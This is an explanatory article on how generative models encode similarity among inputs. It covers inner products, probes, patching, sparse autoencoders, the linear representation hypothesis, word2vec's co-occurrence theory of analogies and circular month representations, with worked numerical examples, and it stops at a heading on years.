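# How generative models represent and use similarity among their inputs

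## Background: vectors, similarity and the tools for studying them

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of text or images to produce new examples of the same kind. The language models behind chatbots generate text, and image generators produce pictures. Such a model turns every word, sentence or picture into a list of numbers, and related inputs usually get related lists. In several language models, the lists for the months of the year, treated as points in space, lie on a circle, and a simple formula recovers a city's latitude and longitude from the numbers for its name. Researchers study these arrangements to learn where they come from and whether they affect what the model produces.

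A vector is a fixed-length list of numbers. The representation of an input at some point in a model's computation is the vector the model holds for that input at that point. "Embedding" is a narrower term for the vector that the model has learned for one item, such as a word, and looks up each time the item occurs.

### How a text model makes a prediction

Software cuts text into tokens, which are words and word fragments. Given some text, a text model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To write a sentence, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the larger model has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and works with vectors of 2,880 numbers. Its table of embeddings alone therefore holds about 579 million numbers.

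Most text models are transformers, a network design that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains step by step. The model looks up the embedding of each token and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers (36 in gpt-oss-120b). Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both blocks add their result to the existing vector, so the vector entering any layer equals the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The token "bank" starts with the same embedding in "river bank" and "savings bank", and the two vectors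 become different as attention adds information from the preceding word.

After the last layer the model has to turn a vector into a prediction. It uses the vector at the final position, since attention reaches only backwards and no other position has had access to the whole text. Call this the context vector, $h$. Each token $t$ also has an output vector $u_t$, and the token's score is the inner product $h \cdot u_t$ (defined just below). A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

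$$P(t \mid \text{text}) = \frac{e^{h \cdot u_t}}{\sum_s e^{h \cdot u_s}}$$

### Measuring similarity

Three short vectors are enough to show the measures at work: $a = (1, 2)$, $b = (2, 1)$ and $c = (3, 3)$.

The inner product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For $a = (1, 2)$, $b = (2, 1)$ and $c = (3, 3)$, this gives $a \cdot b = 1 \times 2 + 2 \times 1 = 4$ and $a \cdot c = 3 + 6 = 9$. The inner product depends on the vectors' lengths as well as how closely their directions agree. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the inner product by both lengths. A vector's length is the square root of its inner product with itself, which is $\sqrt{5}$ for $a$ and $b$ and $\sqrt{18}$ for $c$, so the cosine is $4/5 = 0.80$ for $a$ and $b$ and about 0.95 for $a$ and $c$. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between the vectors' end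 points, which is about 1.41 from $a$ to $b$ and 2.24 from $a$ to $c$. The vector most like $a$ is therefore $c$ by angle but $b$ by distance, so anyone who claims that two inputs are "close" inside a model needs to state the measure used.

The Gram matrix collects all the inner products in one table:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| b | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| c | 9 | 9 | 18 |

Every length, angle and distance in the set can be computed from this table. For example, the squared distance from $a$ to $c$ is $5 + 18 - 2 \times 9 = 5$. The table therefore contains the set's similarity structure, meaning all its pairwise similarities, under any of the three measures. It doesn't record the vectors' orientation, since rotating all three by the same angle changes their coordinates but none of the table's entries. This suits transformers because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating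 the residual stream together with the weights that interact with it would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

Principal components describe the directions in which a set of vectors spreads out. Subtracting the average of the three vectors, $(2, 2)$, leaves $(-1, 0)$, $(0, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$. Their squared lengths sum to 4, of which 3 lies along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$, the first principal component, and 1 lies along $(1, -1)$, the second. Researchers can't directly plot vectors with thousands of dimensions, so they plot the vectors' coordinates along the first two or three principal components. Most published pictures of circles and maps inside models are plots of this kind.

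Unlike rotation, stretching the vectors can change their cosines without changing the model's predictions. If we double the first coordinate of every context vector and halve the first coordinate of every output vector, all the scores and therefore the predictions stay the same, but the cosine between $a$ and $b$ rises from 0.80 to 0.86. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, make the general point that cosines and principal components depend on a choice of inner product, and that at some places in a transformer the model's function does not determine that choice. Their main example is the attention block, which matches "query" vectors against "key" vectors. Any invertible linear change to the queries, with a compensating change to the keys, leaves the model's function unchanged, so the angle between two queries depends on which of many equivalent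 sets of weights training happened to produce. This change does not affect the residual stream, where angles are less arbitrary.

### Why prediction favours grouping

Since a token's score is an inner product, two context vectors that lie close together must give the token similar scores. The gap between the scores can never exceed the distance between the context vectors times the length of the output vector:

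$$|h \cdot u_t - h' \cdot u_t| \le \|h - h'\| \, \|u_t\|$$

Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens, "x" with output vector $(1, 0)$ and "y" with output vector $(0, 1)$. The context vector $a = (1, 2)$ gives "y" a probability of 73%. The nearby vector $(1.1, 1.9)$ gives it 69%, while $b$ gives it only 27%. A model that should continue "The capital of France is" and "The French capital is called" with the same word can do so by giving the two texts nearby context vectors. It could also keep those vectors far apart, but then the output vectors would have to favour that word at both positions.

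Closeness also affects what the model learns. Suppose that "y" is the right continuation for context $a$, and that a training step adjusts only the output vectors. The standard training rule adds $ka$, a small multiple of $a$, to the output vector of "y". The score of "y" then rises by $5k$ in context $a$, by $4k$ in context $b$ and by $9k$ in context $c$. The numbers 5, 4 and 9 are the first row of the Gram matrix. Training on one input therefore changes the score of "y" for other inputs in proportion to their inner products with it, whether or not "y" is the right answer for them.

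In a real network, each training step changes every layer at once, so the relevant similarity is between gradients. Two inputs are similar in this sense if the same small changes to the weights push both outputs the same way. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) tracked this similarity on images of handwritten digits and found it relatively stable throughout training. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) cites a similar result for the later training of language models, where the relative influence of one input on another stayed roughly constant. Gradient similarity need not exactly match closeness in the residual stream, so the toy calculation is only a guide to what happens in a deep network.

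However, inputs with the same prediction need not have similar representations. In the two-token example, the prediction depends only on the difference between the two coordinates, so the vectors $(1, 2)$ and $(5, 6)$ give identical probabilities despite being far apart. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) works out the general case, in which any part of the context vector that is orthogonal to all the differences between output vectors has no influence on the prediction. A large vocabulary leaves few such directions. But when a model gives nearly all the probability to one token, its context vector can often change a lot with almost no effect on the prediction.

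*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can make arbitrarily close predictions even when no linear transformation maps one model's representations onto the other's. The construction shuffles the output vectors among the tokens, moves the context vectors to match, and then lengthens all the output vectors. As the output vectors get longer, both models assign higher probability to the same answers, so their predictions converge, but the arrangements of their vectors remain as different as before.

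### Presence, origin and use

It is easy to confuse three questions about any arrangement of representations: whether the structure is present, where it came from, and whether the model uses it when producing an answer.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, complain that the literature often conflates whether a representation is present with whether the model uses it. They separate the step from input to representation, which they call formation, from the step from representation to output, and note that evidence about formation does not show what happens in the second step. In the two-token model, for example, a researcher can compute the sum of the two coordinates exactly from the context vector. The sum may even track something meaningful, such as the length of the text, but it has no influence on the prediction, which depends only on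 the difference between the coordinates. An inert representation is a structure like this, which researchers can read from a model but which does not influence its answer.

Showing where a shape in a model's vectors came from takes separate evidence from showing that the shape exists. If the vectors for the months form a circle, the circle might reflect which words appear near each other in the training text, the demands of a task the model had to learn, or something in the prompt. Researchers usually test a suspected source by deriving the shape from it mathematically, or by changing the source and seeing whether the shape changes too.

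### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read a property off a representation. They collect representations of many inputs, label each input with the property, fit weights $W$ and an offset $b$ so that $Wh + b$ predicts the label from the representation $h$, and test the result on new inputs. Most probes are linear, like this one, because a more powerful probe might work out the answer itself instead of finding it in the representation. A probe may fail only because the researchers chose the wrong property. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99%. A successful probe shows that the representation contains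 the property, but not that the model uses it.

Causal interventions test whether a model uses a structure found in its representations. In patching, the most common kind, researchers run the model on a source input and store its representation at some layer. They then run the model on a different input and replace all or part of its representation at that layer with the stored one. If the model uses the structure as they suppose, the output should change as predicted, and unrelated parts of the output should stay the same. In the two-token model, with $a$ as the input and $c$ as the source, copying only the part of $c$ along $(1, 1)$ turns $a$ into $(2.5, 3.5)$ and leaves the probability of "y" at 73%. Copying only the part along $(1, -1)$ turns $a$ into $(1.5, 1.5)$ and lowers the probability to 50%. Results are harder to interpret in a large model. A patch may have no effect because another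 position or layer holds a copy of the same information, and a patch with a large effect may have produced a vector that no real text would produce.

Both of these methods require a researcher to guess the property in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to do without the guess. It is a separate small network that takes a representation $h$ and rebuilds it as a sum of vectors $d_i$, called atoms, from a large learned dictionary. Each atom has an activation $z_i$, which is zero for most atoms on any given input. Training minimises

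$$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|, \qquad \hat{h} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active atom, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, so the network learns to describe each input with a few atoms. People then look at the inputs that activate an atom and try to name what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues, whose work Lee and colleagues also survey, found an atom for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they increased its activation, the model wrote more about the bridge. This intervention was a separate step from training the SAE. The training objective doesn't measure whether the model uses an atom, and it doesn't prevent a concept from being split across several atoms if its representations lie along a curve.

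### The linear representation hypothesis

Linear probes and SAEs rest on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network encodes each concept as a direction in its representation space. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes this as a sum. If an input involves concepts $C_1, \dots, C_n$, and each has its own vector $c_i$, then the input's representation is $h = c_1 + \dots + c_n$. Lee and colleagues found that 16 papers had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2023, and 612 by December 2025.

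Papers differ in how much they take the hypothesis to claim. The strong version says that all the features a network uses are linear directions, and a handful of counterexamples have already refuted it. The weak version says that some are. Lee and colleagues object that no experiment could refute the weak version, since a defender can always reply that a feature found to be nonlinear is not one of the "some". They propose testing one claim at a time, for a named model, layer, feature and set of inputs, and stating whether the claim is about the feature's presence or its use. This seems right, although it replaces a general hypothesis about neural networks with a great many narrow ones.

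Their survey also describes a mismatch that nobody has fully explained. The main mathematical arguments for linear directions apply to the last layer, where the model takes the inner product with the output vectors, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

Yao and colleagues add that "direction" can refer to several objects. It can mean a displacement, the vector to add to a representation in order to change a concept, or it can mean the weights of a probe that detects the concept. Software stores both as lists of the same length, but rescaling the representations changes them differently. If someone doubles the first coordinate of every representation, the first coordinate of the displacement must also double, while the first weight of the probe must halve. The weights of a probe that detects a concept well are therefore not necessarily the right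 vector to add to change that concept.

A concept may also need more than one direction. Months arranged on a circle span a plane, and no single line in that plane can represent the order of all twelve around the year. The circle counts against the claim that every concept is one direction. It is compatible with the looser claim that every concept has its own subspace of a few dimensions, but that claim doesn't specify what shape the points form within the subspace.

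## Words: grouping by shared company and the king-queen analogy

Some programs learn word embeddings only from how often each pair of words appears close together. They rely on the distributional hypothesis, which the linguist Zellig Harris proposed in 1954 and which holds that the words found near a word reveal much of its meaning. "Color" and "colour" rarely appear in the same article, but both appear near "red", "bright" and "paint", so a program that compares their neighbours can group them even if the two never appear together.

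### How word2vec trains on neighbouring words

The best-known program of this kind is word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013. It is much simpler than a transformer and has no attention. Each word $i$ has two vectors, $w_i$ for the word itself and $w'_i$ for the word as a neighbour. The program trains on real pairs, which are words found near each other in the text, and random pairs, which it draws without regard to the text. For a word $i$ and a neighbour $j$ with inner product $x = w_i \cdot w'_j$, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-x})$ if the pair is real and $\log(1+e^{x})$ if it is random. Training therefore raises the inner product for real pairs and lowers it for random ones.

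Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that a real pair consists of $i$ and $j$, and let $P_i$ and $P_j$ be the frequencies of the two words. A random pair then consists of $i$ and $j$ with probability $P_iP_j$. If we ignore some adjustments that word2vec makes for very common words, the upward and downward pushes on $x$ cancel when

$$\frac{P_{ij}}{1+e^{x}} = \frac{P_iP_j\,e^{x}}{1+e^{x}}, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad x = \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}$$

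This logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. It is zero if they appear together as often as they would by chance, and positive if they do so more often.

Levy and Goldberg derived this result in 2014 by assuming that training can set every inner product independently, which is never true in practice. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, while a table of 200-dimensional embeddings has only 2 million numbers. The embeddings therefore have to compress the PMI table, and their result does not show which compression word2vec finds.

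### The matrix M* and its eigenvectors

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, answer this for a close approximation of word2vec. Their answer uses a normalised co-occurrence matrix, $M^\star$, with one row and one column for each word:

$$M^\star_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}$$

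The numerator is the excess of real co-occurrence over chance, and the denominator is the average of the two. For pairs that co-occur at close to the chance rate, $M^\star$ is almost equal to PMI. The two come apart for pairs that almost never meet:

| Co-occurrence relative to chance | PMI | M* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.30 | 1.64 |
| 2 times | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| equal | 0 | 0 |
| half | −0.69 | −0.67 |
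| one hundredth | −4.61 | −1.96 |

PMI falls towards minus infinity as co-occurrence approaches zero, so the best least-squares compression of PMI uses most of its capacity to fit the huge negative entries of pairs that hardly ever occur. $M^\star$ avoids this problem because it never goes below −2.

Karkada and colleagues replaced word2vec's loss with a polynomial that matches it when the embeddings are small, used one table of vectors instead of two, and weighted the word pairs so that each counts equally. The loss then becomes, up to a constant, the squared difference between $M^\star$ and the Gram matrix of the embeddings. The solution is a standard piece of linear algebra. An eigenvector of $M^\star$ is a list $\phi$ with one number for each word that the matrix only rescales, so that $M^\star\phi = \lambda\phi$, and the factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. The best $d$-dimensional embeddings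 use the $d$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Up to a rotation, coordinate $\mu$ of word $i$ is

$$w_{i\mu} = \sqrt{\lambda_\mu}\,\phi_\mu(i) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_\mu}}\sum_j M^\star_{ij}\,\phi_\mu(j)$$

The second form follows from the definition of an eigenvector, and it shows why shared company leads to grouping. Each coordinate of a word's embedding is a weighted sum of the entries in that word's row of $M^\star$. "Color" and "colour" have similar rows, so they get similar embeddings, regardless of the entry for the pair itself.

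In 2020, *The Spectral Underpinning of word2vec* had already shown that for small vectors, word2vec's objective approximates a decomposition of this kind. Karkada and colleagues also tested how much the simplifications reduce accuracy. They used 2 billion words of Wikipedia, a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200-dimensional embeddings, which they evaluated on a standard set of analogy questions. Ordinary word2vec scored 68.0%, embeddings computed directly from the eigenvectors of $M^\star$ scored 66.3%, and those computed from PMI in the same way scored only 8.4%. On the MEN test, which compares a program's ranking of word pairs by similarity with a human ranking, the rank correlation was 0.744 for word2vec and 0.755 for $M^\star$. This is good evidence that $M^\star$ contains most of what word2vec extracts from text, at least at this modest scale.

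The leading components are also easy to interpret. The words closest to word2vec's first component are personal names such as "jones", "scott" and "gary". Words close to the second include "government" and "council", and words close to the third include "adjacent" and "located". Karkada and colleagues interpret the three as biography, government and geography, all common topics on Wikipedia. By the hundredth component, the closest words ("il", "northern", "di", "worker") have no obvious theme.

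### Four words worked through

Take a vocabulary of four words, in the order king, queen, man, woman. Let $r = (1, 1, -1, -1)$ record whether each word is royal and $g = (1, -1, 1, -1)$ whether it is masculine. Suppose that $M^\star = 0.6\,rr^\top + 0.3\,gg^\top$, which means that two words gain 0.6 if they agree on royalty and lose 0.6 if they don't, and likewise 0.3 for gender:

| | king | queen | man | woman |
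|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| queen | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| man | −0.3 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| woman | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The numbers are invented, but we can read them as frequencies. The entry of 0.3 means that "king" and "queen" appear together about 35% more often than they would by chance.

The eigenvectors are $r$ and $g$, each divided by 2 to give it length one, and the eigenvalues are $0.6 \times 4 = 2.4$ and $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$. The first coordinate of every word is therefore $\pm\sqrt{2.4}/2 = \pm 0.775$, and the second is $\pm\sqrt{1.2}/2 = \pm 0.548$:

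- king = (0.775, 0.548)
- queen = (0.775, −0.548)
- man = (−0.775, 0.548)
- woman = (−0.775, −0.548)

Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives $(0.775, -0.548)$, which is exactly "queen". The step from "man" to "woman" is the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so the four points form a parallelogram (here a rectangle), even though the training objective does not include analogies.

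The components don't all appear at once. If training starts from very small vectors, Karkada and colleagues find that each component grows along an S-shaped curve, independently of the others. Let $s_\mu^2$ be the sum of the squared coordinates along component $\mu$. It rises from its starting value to $\lambda_\mu$, and gets halfway at about the time

$$\tau_\mu = \frac{1}{\lambda_\mu}\ln\frac{\lambda_\mu}{s_\mu^2(0)}$$

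With a starting value of 0.0001, royalty reaches its halfway point at time 4.2 and gender at 7.8. At time 5, "king" is at about $(0.72, 0.10)$ and "queen" at $(0.72, -0.10)$, so the embeddings already separate royalty from commoners but hardly separate the sexes. Stopping training early so has much the same effect as using fewer dimensions. In real word2vec, the components mix slightly as they grow, but the measured curves follow the prediction well. The derivation for random starting values is not fully rigorous.

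Real word2vec also has a second table, which makes the arrangement less certain. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that a change to one table can offset any invertible linear change to the other, the same freedom that Yao and colleagues described for queries and keys in attention. They resolve this by assuming that the second table starts as a rotated copy of the first, so that training keeps the two aligned. The embeddings then follow the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute size, including negative ones. Any linear change would preserve an exact parallelogram, but not the lengths and angles around it.

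### Why attributes produce parallelograms

The four-word matrix had parallelograms built into it, so it doesn't explain why the statistics of English should have this form. An earlier line of work tries to explain this with ratios. How many times more often a context word such as "she" appears near "queen" than near "king" should be about the same as for "woman" and "man". If this holds exactly for every context word, and the embeddings have enough dimensions to reproduce the PMI table in full, the analogy follows. But neither condition holds in practice, and the argument doesn't explain why analogies already work with few dimensions.

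Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, offer a model that does. Each word is a list of $d$ attributes $\alpha^{(k)}$, such as royal or not and masculine or feminine, with values +1 and −1. Each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the rest. In the simplest version, where both values of each attribute are equally common, the effects multiply:

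$$\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j} = \prod_{k=1}^{d}\left(1 + s_k\,\alpha_i^{(k)}\alpha_j^{(k)}\right)$$

The number $s_k$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of attribute $k$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each term in the sum has only two possible values, one for words that agree on the attribute and one for words that disagree, so we can write it as a constant plus a multiple of $\alpha_i^{(k)}\alpha_j^{(k)}$:

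$$\text{PMI}_{ij} = \delta + \sum_{k=1}^{d}\gamma_k\,\alpha_i^{(k)}\alpha_j^{(k)}$$

Apart from the constant, this is the same pattern as the four-word matrix, with 0.6 and 0.3 in place of the $\gamma_k$. Each attribute has its own component, and a word's coordinate along it depends only on whether the word has the attribute. Changing "masculine" to "feminine" therefore moves every word by the same vector, and the parallelograms are exact however strong the attributes are.

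The logarithm is essential here because, with two attributes, the raw ratio multiplies out to include a term in $s_1s_2$. This term adds a component equal to royalty times gender, whose values for king, queen, man and woman are proportional to 1, −1, −1 and 1. Along this component, king minus man plus woman is $1 + 1 + 1 = 3$, while queen is −1. If the attributes are weak, the product term is small and a low-dimensional embedding leaves it out, but as dimensions are added, the embedding includes it and the analogy fails. Korchinski and colleagues found that, on Wikipedia, embeddings from the logarithm solved more analogies than embeddings from the raw ratio. $M^\star$ stays close to the logarithm, which fits with its good scores.

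English doesn't have a word for every combination of attributes, so Korchinski and colleagues tested whether analogies survive when most of the words are missing. They simulated 12 attributes, which allow 4,096 words, then kept a random 15% of the words and added noise to their co-occurrence rates. The analogies still worked very well once the embeddings had 12 or more dimensions. Their model also fits the spread of eigenvalues measured on Wikipedia better than an older theory, which treated meanings as evenly scattered in all directions and so implied that the important eigenvalues would be nearly equal.

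The independence assumption is harder to defend, because words like "bank" have several unrelated meanings and some attributes apply only within a category, as in taxonomies of animals. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out both. In the model, independent attributes are enough to produce parallelograms, and the Wikipedia results suggest that attributes in English are close enough to independent for some relations. Replacing the yes-or-no attributes with continuous ones in the same approach gives circles and curves for dates.

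### Removing the pairs themselves

In 2020, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos tested whether the analogy works only because texts so often mention kings with queens and men with women. They removed from the training text all sentences containing both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman", and the linear analogies persisted, according to Korchinski and colleagues' description of the experiment.

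The four-word example shows how this can happen. If only the entries for king–queen and man–woman are set to zero, the two largest eigenvalues change from 2.4 and 1.2 to 2.1 and 1.5, but their eigenvectors are still $r$ and $g$. In two dimensions, "king" moves to $(0.725, 0.612)$, the other words shift correspondingly, and king minus man plus woman still equals "queen" exactly. The remaining entries, such as the one for "king" and "woman", also contain the information about gender.

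The deletion has an even smaller effect in a large vocabulary. With 12 attributes and all 4,096 words, there are 2,048 pairs that differ only in gender, and deleting them changes 4,096 of the matrix's 16.8 million entries. Korchinski and colleagues show that such a change can shift the eigenvalues by an amount of order $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, while the eigenvalues that carry the attributes are of order 4,096. If those eigenvalues are well separated, their eigenvectors barely move. Korchinski and colleagues also set the matrix entries for the analogy pairs to zero in a Wikipedia experiment, and accuracy fell only slightly. This is milder than deleting sentences, since a deleted sentence also takes away the pair's co-occurrences with every other word in it. Still, the two experiments agree, and together they make it unlikely that direct pairing produces the parallelogram.

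### What analogy scores measure

The usual scoring rule makes analogy tests easier than they sound. The program computes king minus man plus woman and picks the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the result, excluding the three words in the question. Suppose that "man" and "woman" differ less than "king" and "queen" do, with "man" at $(-0.775, 0.2)$ and "woman" at $(-0.775, -0.2)$. The result is then $(0.775, 0.148)$, which is closer to "king" than to "queen". Because "king" is excluded, the program answers "queen" and is marked correct, even though the step from "man" to "woman" is less than half as long as the step from "king" to "queen". A high score therefore doesn't establish that the two steps are equal.

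A second weakness is that the score measures only whether the right word came first. In the four-word example with the pairs deleted, a third component appears with eigenvalue 0.3. Including it lowers the cosine between king minus man plus woman and "queen" from 1 to 0.54, yet "queen" is still the closest of the four words. On a large scale, Karkada and colleagues (2025) found that as they added dimensions, the cosine between the predicted and correct vectors fell sharply, but accuracy often stayed high. Their explanation is that all the embeddings move further apart in more dimensions, so "Tokyo" can remain the closest word to Japan plus Paris minus France even as the prediction gets worse, because fewer other words are nearby.

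One reply is to drop the exclusion rule. Korchinski and colleagues measure accuracy by searching the whole vocabulary, including the words in the question. In their noiseless model, which uses simulated words, the logarithm reaches 100% accuracy once there is a dimension for each attribute.

A better reply is to measure the difference vectors directly. Karkada and colleagues took around 30 word pairs for a relation, such as "went" and "going", subtracted one embedding from the other in each, and computed the Gram matrix of the differences. This matrix would have a single nonzero eigenvalue if all the differences were equal, and many of similar size if they were unrelated. The result was in between, with one eigenvalue well above the rest, whose spread looked like random noise. The large eigenvalue corresponded closely to the average difference vector, and relations where it stood out more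 from the noise had higher analogy scores.

The parallelograms exist, but they are approximate, because word pairs with the same relation share a step and each pair also deviates from it. The shared step usually combines a few of the leading components, and is rarely a single "gender" or "tense" axis as in the four-word example. Adding dimensions helps as long as they capture more of the shared step, but after that they mostly add noise.

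### Vector addition inside language models

In all these tests, a researcher adds and subtracts the vectors. Because word2vec itself never solves an analogy, its parallelograms show that the structure is present, but not that any model uses it.

A transformer block could use this geometry by adding a step to the residual stream. In the four-word example, adding $(0, -1.096)$ would turn "king" into "queen" and "man" into "woman". Adding the right step for capitals could turn a representation of Poland into one of Warsaw. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) argues that something like this does happen. Karkada and colleagues (2026) cite it as evidence that language models use the parallelogram geometry of analogies to complete relational tasks. This is a stronger claim than that a model's embeddings contain parallelograms,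 and supporting it requires interventions. If a model answers by adding a common step, then taking the step it adds for one country and adding it to the representation of another should make the model name the second country's capital.

It is less clear how far the word2vec theory explains a language model's parallelograms. $M^\star$ records only pairs of words, while a language model learns which word follows a whole stretch of text. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the approach to this setting and describes how concepts can emerge as principal components of the training statistics. It also gives exact formulas for the course of training under a simplified loss. But a transformer can add its step to a vector that already reflects the intended meaning of "bank", while word2vec has only one vector that mixes both meanings.

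## Months, years and places: why they form circles, curves and maps

The attributes that separate "king" from "queen" have two values each, but the time of year, the date of an event and the location of a city vary along a scale, and language models arrange the words for them in other shapes. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found the twelve months in calendar order on a circle inside Mistral 7B, and the years of the twentieth century along a curve inside the older GPT-2. The best-known evidence for places comes from probes.

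### Reading a map from place names

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of 39,585 places through Meta's Llama-2 models and stored the residual stream at the last token of each name. They fitted a linear probe for latitude and longitude on some of the places and tested it on the rest. They did the same for dates, such as the death years of 37,539 historical figures. They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. R² is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that always guesses the average.

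| What the probe predicts | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Coordinates of places in the US | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Year of death of historical figures | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Publication date of news headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 |

Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did little better than linear ones.

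Gurnee and Tegmark note that a probe's predictions could look like a map even if the model had only one direction for each country and no other information about location. The probe could learn from its training labels which coordinates to assign to each direction. To test this, they left out one country at a time when fitting the probe. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predictions landed closer to its true location than its own prediction did. Random guesses would give an error of 0.5. In the largest model, leaving out countries raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe tended to place the left-out countries in the right geographic direction from the others but in the wrong absolute position, which Gurnee and Tegmark call weak evidence that the model itself has the geometry.

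### Why the months form a circle

Karkada and colleagues (2026) derive all three arrangements from the co-occurrence matrix $M^\star$. They assume translation symmetry, which for months means that co-occurrence depends only on the interval between them. "January" and "February" should then appear together about as often, relative to chance, as "November" and "December". The entry for two months that are $d$ months apart can therefore be written as $C(d)$. The entries for the months form a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above it shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front.

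The eigenvectors of a circulant table are waves. Take the wave $\phi(j) = \cos(2\pi kj/12)$, which completes $k$ cycles in a year. Multiplying it by row $i$ of the table gives

$$\sum_j C(j-i)\cos\frac{2\pi kj}{12} = \left(\sum_d C(d)\cos\frac{2\pi kd}{12}\right)\cos\frac{2\pi ki}{12}$$

Expanding the cosine also produces a sine term, but this cancels because $C$ is the same for $d$ months forward and $d$ months back. The table has only rescaled the wave, so the wave is an eigenvector, and the bracket is its eigenvalue $\lambda_k$. The sine wave with the same $k$ has the same eigenvalue. If association fades with distance, the pair with one cycle per year has the largest eigenvalue, apart possibly from the constant wave, which disappears when researchers subtract the average month. The first two coordinates of month $i$ are therefore

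$$\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_1}{6}}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi i}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi i}{12}\right)$$

This is a circle with one month every 30 degrees.

The four seasons give a smaller example. Suppose that a season has an entry of 0.8 with itself, 0.1 with each neighbour and −0.4 with the opposite season. The pair of waves with one cycle per year has eigenvalue $0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2$, and the wave with two cycles has eigenvalue $0.8 - 0.1 - 0.4 - 0.1 = 0.2$. The coordinates are:

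- spring = (0.775, 0, 0.224)
- summer = (0, 0.775, −0.224)
- autumn = (−0.775, 0, 0.224)
- winter = (0, −0.775, −0.224)

The first two coordinates put the seasons on a circle, and the third raises and lowers alternate seasons, which bends the circle into a saddle. Three-dimensional plots of the months show the same saddle, which researchers have compared to a Pringles crisp.

How strongly the circle bends depends on how quickly association fades. On Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues found that it falls roughly exponentially with the interval between two months. Let the year run from $x = -1$ to $x = 1$, and let $C(\Delta x) = \sum_n e^{-|\Delta x + 2n|/\sigma}$, where the sum is there because "January" in a text may refer to last January or next January as well as the nearest one. With many evenly spaced words, the squared amplitude of the $n$th pair of waves is

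$$a_n^2 = \frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k_n^2}, \qquad k_n = \pi n$$

If $\sigma = 1$, each term of the sum shrinks by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) over half a year, and the first three squared amplitudes are in the ratio of about 1 : 0.27 : 0.12. The exact formula for twelve words gives 1 : 0.29 : 0.15. The circle then accounts for about 61% of the variance among the months, and a flat plot leaves out the rest.

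*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) checked the assumption on a different sample of Wikipedia, with 17 million words. The averages for each interval still accounted for 87% of the variation in the month table's entries. The first four components of the embeddings matched the predicted waves with an average cosine of 0.96, compared with 0.35 with shuffled month labels.

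The theory also extends to other symmetries. This is a harder test than finding another circle, because a different symmetry should produce a different shape. In 371 chorales by Bach, the co-occurrence of the 24 major and minor chords stays roughly the same if every chord moves by the same pitch interval, or if an inversion swaps major and minor chords. The theory therefore predicts two interleaved circles, one major and one minor, and the measured embeddings matched this prediction with a cosine of 0.98. For stars and other objects in the sky, where the symmetry is rotation in three dimensions, the theory predicts a sphere with higher harmonics. The match was much looser, with a cosine of 0.55 for embeddings from four astronomy books.

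### Why the years form a rippled line

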